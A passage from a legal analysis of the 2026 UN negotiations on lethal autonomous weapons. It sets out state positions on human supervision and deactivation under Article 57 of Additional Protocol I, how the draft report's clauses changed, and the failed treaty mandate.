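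The United States also objected to a clause in the chair's text that allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use will comply with IHL. It agreed that people must make certain judgements in good faith, on the information available at the time, but denied that the law requires a specific determination of compliance. This objection applies to one version of the human-judgement requirement. An operator can stop a munition because there is a bus on the road without having determined that the rest of the attack complies with IHL.

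Israel's position is harder to reconcile with a duty to supervise. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome that IHL requires rather than on "specific decision-making processes". It said people could exercise judgement through the weapon's design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, "without implying continuous human supervision". If the law requires only a particular outcome, no specific precaution can be compulsory as long as the attack achieves that outcome.

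But the rules on precautions are partly about process. Suppose a gun crew shells a building without trying to find out what it is, and it turns out to be a barracks. The outcome is lawful, but the crew has still failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm also applies before anyone knows how the attack will turn out. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so the argument against its position must rest on the customary versions of these duties.

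Israel is right that the law does not require continuous supervision of every weapon. The alternatives it lists include sensible precautions, which may be enough in a short attack over empty ground. But they do not show that an attacker may omit a further precaution that would save lives and add little burden.

Russia took a different position, accepting that people must exercise control over autonomous weapons but saying that the specific methods are "at the discretion of the state concerned". Read narrowly, this is compatible with the conditional duty, because Article 57 doesn't mention operators or screens, and a state that protects the bus equally well by some other means has complied. A broader reading would let a state decide for itself whether it had taken enough precautions. That conflicts with the Protocol, to which Russia is a party, because "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances,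 and a government can be wrong about what was practicable.

Russia also objected to references to the anticipated effects of an attack, and asked who would decide whether someone had forecast them correctly. This is a real difficulty, but Article 57 already raises it. The United Kingdom reminded the meeting that the article requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage.

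The British view gives less support to either side. The United Kingdom stressed that people must make the judgements the law requires, and that "measures of control" give effect to those judgements. These measures can apply to the weapon, its users or the place where they use it. The United Kingdom also warned against concentrating on one point in a weapon's life, since testing and governance matter too. Supervision fits this approach as one measure among others. A munition that nobody can recall would also fit it if other measures had made the attack safe enough.

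| Objection | State that made it | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Threats arrive within seconds | Singapore | Feasibility in some attacks |
| No attack can be aborted after a certain point | Finland | Feasibility just before impact |
| The weapon's software can abort by itself | Finland | The need for an operator |
| Communications fail under jamming | Türkiye | Feasibility in some attacks |
| Some weapons cannot be deactivated | India | Feasibility, if no other weapon would do |
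| Autonomous weapons reduce harm | Russia | Possibly that supervision would help |
| Human control is not a customary rule | Türkiye, United States | The human-judgement requirement |
| IHL prescribes outcomes, not decision-making | Israel | The conditional duty itself |
| Each state chooses its methods of control | Russia | The conditional duty, if the discretion has no limits |

### Care and capacity

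Several governments wanted a firmer duty. Austria said it could not accept wording that treated "a one-off pre-intervention authorisation" as sufficient, and wanted the text to mention changing circumstances and reassessment. Sri Lanka went further, calling the idea of indirect control "a critical legal loophole" because it could reduce control to programming before the mission. It also said that operating without continuous oversight undermines distinction and precaution.

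Norway relied most directly on Article 57. It thought the chair's text suggested that a decision before activation is enough, which may be true in some attacks "but it would not always be the case". It said the duty of constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change. Norway therefore proposed adding to the Irish amendment that people must be able to act on their judgements "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

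Norway's argument is close to the one earlier writers made from constant care, but Norway is a party to the Protocol and presented the argument as a reading of the treaty. The argument also allows for attacks in which little can change and no reassessment is needed. Norway did not say what happens if reassessment is required but no link is possible. A strict reading would prohibit the attacker from using the weapon, while a conditional duty would permit its use if the attack complies with every other rule.

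Pakistan identified the difference between these governments and the United States. Both sides were willing to say that people should "give effect" to their judgements, but Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is "an ability to act". A commander can take great care by studying the road, choosing a quiet hour and setting a short timer, yet still use a munition that nobody can call back. That may be enough if the law requires only care, but not if it requires capacity.

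Under the conditional duty to supervise, a careful commander also provides the capacity to do so. A commander who could easily have kept a working link, and knew that it would probably save lives, did not take every feasible precaution just by studying the road before launch. Where a link was impossible, the commander can only be asked to take care before launch, choose another way to attack, or not attack.

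### The American proposal

The United States spoke again that afternoon and proposed wording very close to the conditional duty. It acknowledged Ireland's worry about long gaps between a person's judgement and the use of force. In response, it suggested a new measure under which armed forces would, where feasible, take steps to call off, pause or redirect a strike, or find some other way to watch the weapon and step in, as far as the rules on attacks required this.

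This covers both parts of supervision, since a person must monitor the weapon and be able to stop it. It applies only where that is feasible, and it ties the measure to existing IHL, including precautions in attack. The United States noted that the GGE had agreed in 2019 that the rules could require intervention in a weapon's operation, to the extent feasible.

This has limited significance. The United States was negotiating over a non-binding text, and it had said that morning that such measures are not standards in themselves. It distinguished the new measure from three that it regards as always necessary: use within a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. It said that intervention is "at times not feasible". The phrase "as necessary under these rules" also does not specify how often the rules make intervention necessary,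 so a government could conclude that they almost never do.

Even so, the proposal shows that supporters of a conditional duty only have to persuade the United States that supervision is sometimes necessary to comply with rules it already accepts, not that it should accept a standard of human control. Facts about particular weapons can help to settle this narrower disagreement.

American military policy is similar but less demanding. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require an operator to watch every autonomous weapon, but a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or seek further input from an operator. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden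 or massed attacks are exempt from a special review by senior officials. This exemption gives the armed forces a reason to build in supervision, though a government can adopt such a policy without believing that the law requires it.

### How the deactivation clause changed

The draft's clause on stopping a weapon was originally weaker. The version of 18 December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), provided that the weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain mechanisms that destroy, deactivate or neutralise them.

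Under the "and/or" wording, a state could provide a link through which an operator stops the munition, a timer that destroys it after an hour, or both. "In a timely manner" is vague because it could mean in time to save the bus or in time to keep the munition from being left behind after the battle.

By September the chair's text was shorter. The United Arab Emirates described the measure as the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner, and Human Rights Watch understood it in much the same way. The text no longer named self-destruction as an alternative. This was only a small improvement for the passengers, because the clause still did not specify that a person must be able to deactivate the weapon, and a self-destruct timer might count as neutralisation.

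Spain wanted to keep the clause's reference to timely deactivation. Russia could accept the clause as it stood, even though it wants each state to choose its own methods. China preferred to say that developers should include "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed, which would let developers decide when they are needed.

The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed to borrow from the 1996 protocol on mines and require feasible measures to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was activated. That requirement would not protect the bus, because a munition looking for troop carriers still serves its purpose when it mistakes the bus for one. To protect the bus, a text would also have to include the separate American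 measure on monitoring and intervention.

States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The 2025 rolling text said that states "should" ensure them. In diplomatic drafting, "should" makes a recommendation, so a state that could easily provide deactivation but did not would not be breaking a rule. In the text before the September meeting, the chair had avoided both "must" and "should" and described the exercise of control as including certain measures.

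Egypt complained that the paragraph did not specify who had to act and contained no verb of obligation, so states could treat the measures as optional. South Korea, Canada, Australia and others were content with this because they think different circumstances call for different measures. Norway called the chair's formula "quite clever", since it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. But the paragraph gives a military lawyer little to apply when a commander asks whether the munition needs a link, because it provides a relevant consideration without settling whether the link is required.

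### The last two days

On Thursday 3 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. He had deleted a paragraph, so the measures moved from paragraph 38 to 37. According to the United Nations transcript, he split one measure in two and made mainly stylistic changes to the others. He listed no change to the deactivation clause.

The revision added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on factors that people should consider when exercising control. Sri Lanka objected that this turned "an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference", according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. It feared that armed forces would call monitoring infeasible in intense fighting and so make unmonitored attacks look lawful. Stop Killer Robots also found the addition worrying.

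Under Article 57, the word "feasible" does not in itself weaken the text, since the treaty uses it and the conditional duty depends on it. Where the word appears matters more. It makes sense to require a commander to supervise a munition as far as feasible. But Sri Lanka was right to question the word's use in the requirement to consider civilians, terrain and the weapon's limits, because a commander can nearly always think about these, even if there is little time.

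Delegates negotiated these paragraphs further in private that night. By Friday the measures had moved again, to paragraph 36, which suggests that the chair had deleted or merged another paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of the last public session before adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards beyond existing IHL. It also understood that they did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye added that paragraph 36 did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits that a person had already authorised, including to protect itself and to navigate.

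The conditional duty is compatible with Türkiye's statement, because supervising a munition is different from steering it and the duty does not apply to every weapon or every phase. The statement would conflict with a rule that someone must always be in direct control, which is closer to what Sri Lanka wanted.

The GGE adopted the report by consensus that evening. The Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 countries had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as the group's final report. When the chair presented it a week later, he said it contained a requirement of control and human judgement, a description of how people exercise them, and "relevant measures". Neither he nor Türkiye quoted the deactivation clause. The clause probably survived in roughly its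 September form, but the public statements do not establish its final wording or whether it still includes "as feasible".

### Which weapons the report covers and what it lost

The measures apply only to weapons that meet the report's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. On Friday the chair put on record the group's understanding that this description covers weapons that choose their own targets from a category or class, but not weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets that people have identified.

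The munition in the bus case is therefore covered, because it searches for any troop carrier. A missile sent after one particular column of tanks is not covered, even if it takes two hours to arrive. During the week, Brazil had worried that a weapon would fall outside the description merely because someone had picked the target, even though the circumstances of the eventual strike might be completely unknown. If civilian cars joined the column during those two hours, the report's measures would not protect the people in them. Article 57 would still apply, since it covers attacks with any weapon.

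The chair's proposals also removed a limit on the number of times a weapon may strike by itself. Human Rights Watch, Ireland, Norway, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the limit included. Norway explained that the weapon would need some kind of fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes. For a munition that cannot be watched continuously, this would at least bring a person back into the attack between strikes. Italy objected that states might respond by deploying more weapons. The chair kept a broader reference to the scale of the operation, which could include such a limit but does not draw a commander's attention to it.

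Earlier drafts had also restricted the weapons to a defined perimeter and to targets that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal of these restrictions, and the ICRC asked for the one on targets to be restored.

On Thursday the chair deleted the paragraph on the manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Germany, Austria and Chile regretted the deletion. The paragraph would probably not have stopped a government from buying munitions without links, because troops could use them lawfully in some places. But it would have put some responsibility on the governments that buy weapons, as well as on the commanders who use them.

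Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". The phrase "control and human judgment" applies it only to "judgment". Pakistan feared that people would take this to mean a machine could control itself. The United States wanted the change partly because weapons have had automated controls for decades. The difference matters for supervision because "control" without "human" covers a timer as well as an operator.

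Austria later told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. It still called the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted to build on it.

### The November conference

The GGE could not make its report binding. It recommended that the Convention's Review Conference in November endorse the report, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

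In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 of the Convention's 128 parties. That narrow majority might have been enough if the parties decided by majority vote, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Russia and the United States had both resisted a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve anything. China and the United Kingdom spoke more cautiously of finding a new mandate that everyone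 could accept.

The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*. Supporters of a firm supervision rule therefore did not get one, and the ICRC's treaty rule remains a proposal.

This failure does not show that existing law lacks a duty to supervise. Some governments opposed a treaty because they think the present rules already cover these weapons. They therefore have to accept whatever those rules require for a munition with a link. They can't coherently claim that Article 57 is sufficient for autonomous weapons but doesn't govern how an attacker uses them.

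### What the report can add to the interpretation of Article 57

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty on making and interpreting treaties, interpreters take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, and of later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning. A consensus report on autonomous weapons might seem to be such an agreement.

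It is a poor fit for three reasons. The first is that the group that agreed to it consisted of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, while Article 57 belongs to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, India, Türkiye and Pakistan are parties to the Convention but not to the Protocol. If the Protocol has 175 parties and at most 123 of them could have joined the consensus, at least 52 had no part in it.

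Governments also said they were not interpreting or changing the law. Portugal, which is a party to the Protocol, told the meeting that "we are not codifying or developing new international law". Türkiye recorded that its agreement did not mean the wording reflects settled customary law, even where the text uses "must". Such statements are meant to stop lawyers from later citing the consensus as proof that governments felt legally bound, and they largely succeed.

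The third difficulty is that the delegates agreed on the wording but disagreed about its meaning. Ireland and the ICRC regarded the measures as obligatory, while Israel regarded them as examples of tools that states may use. Because each side can accept the paragraph on its own reading, it is weak evidence that they share a view of the law.

The report can still help in an argument about a particular attack, because it shows that governments with very different views accept a connection between control, human judgement and the rules on attacks. If the deactivation clause survived, they also accepted that stopping the weapon is a measure to consider. A commander who never thought about stopping it would then find it harder to claim to have considered every feasible precaution. The report can't show that a link was feasible that afternoon, or that an operator would have saved the bus.

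It may have more effect through the people who write military manuals, test weapons and approve purchases. The list of measures gives a reviewer a reason to ask whether the munition can be stopped and, if not, why not. If armies then require links because they believe that Article 57 demands them, and say so, that will be the kind of practice that counts in interpreting a treaty.

For now, individual states' legal opinions carry more weight than the consensus wording. Norway's reading of constant care is the clearest support from a party to the Protocol for a duty to supervise where feasible, because it is based on Article 57 and applies to changes during the weapon's operation. The American proposal carries weight because the United States is outside the Protocol and rejects a standard of human control. On the other side, Israel holds that IHL does not prescribe decision-making processes,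 and Germany holds that it does not require constant oversight. Of these four positions, only Israel's is difficult to reconcile with a duty to supervise where feasible.
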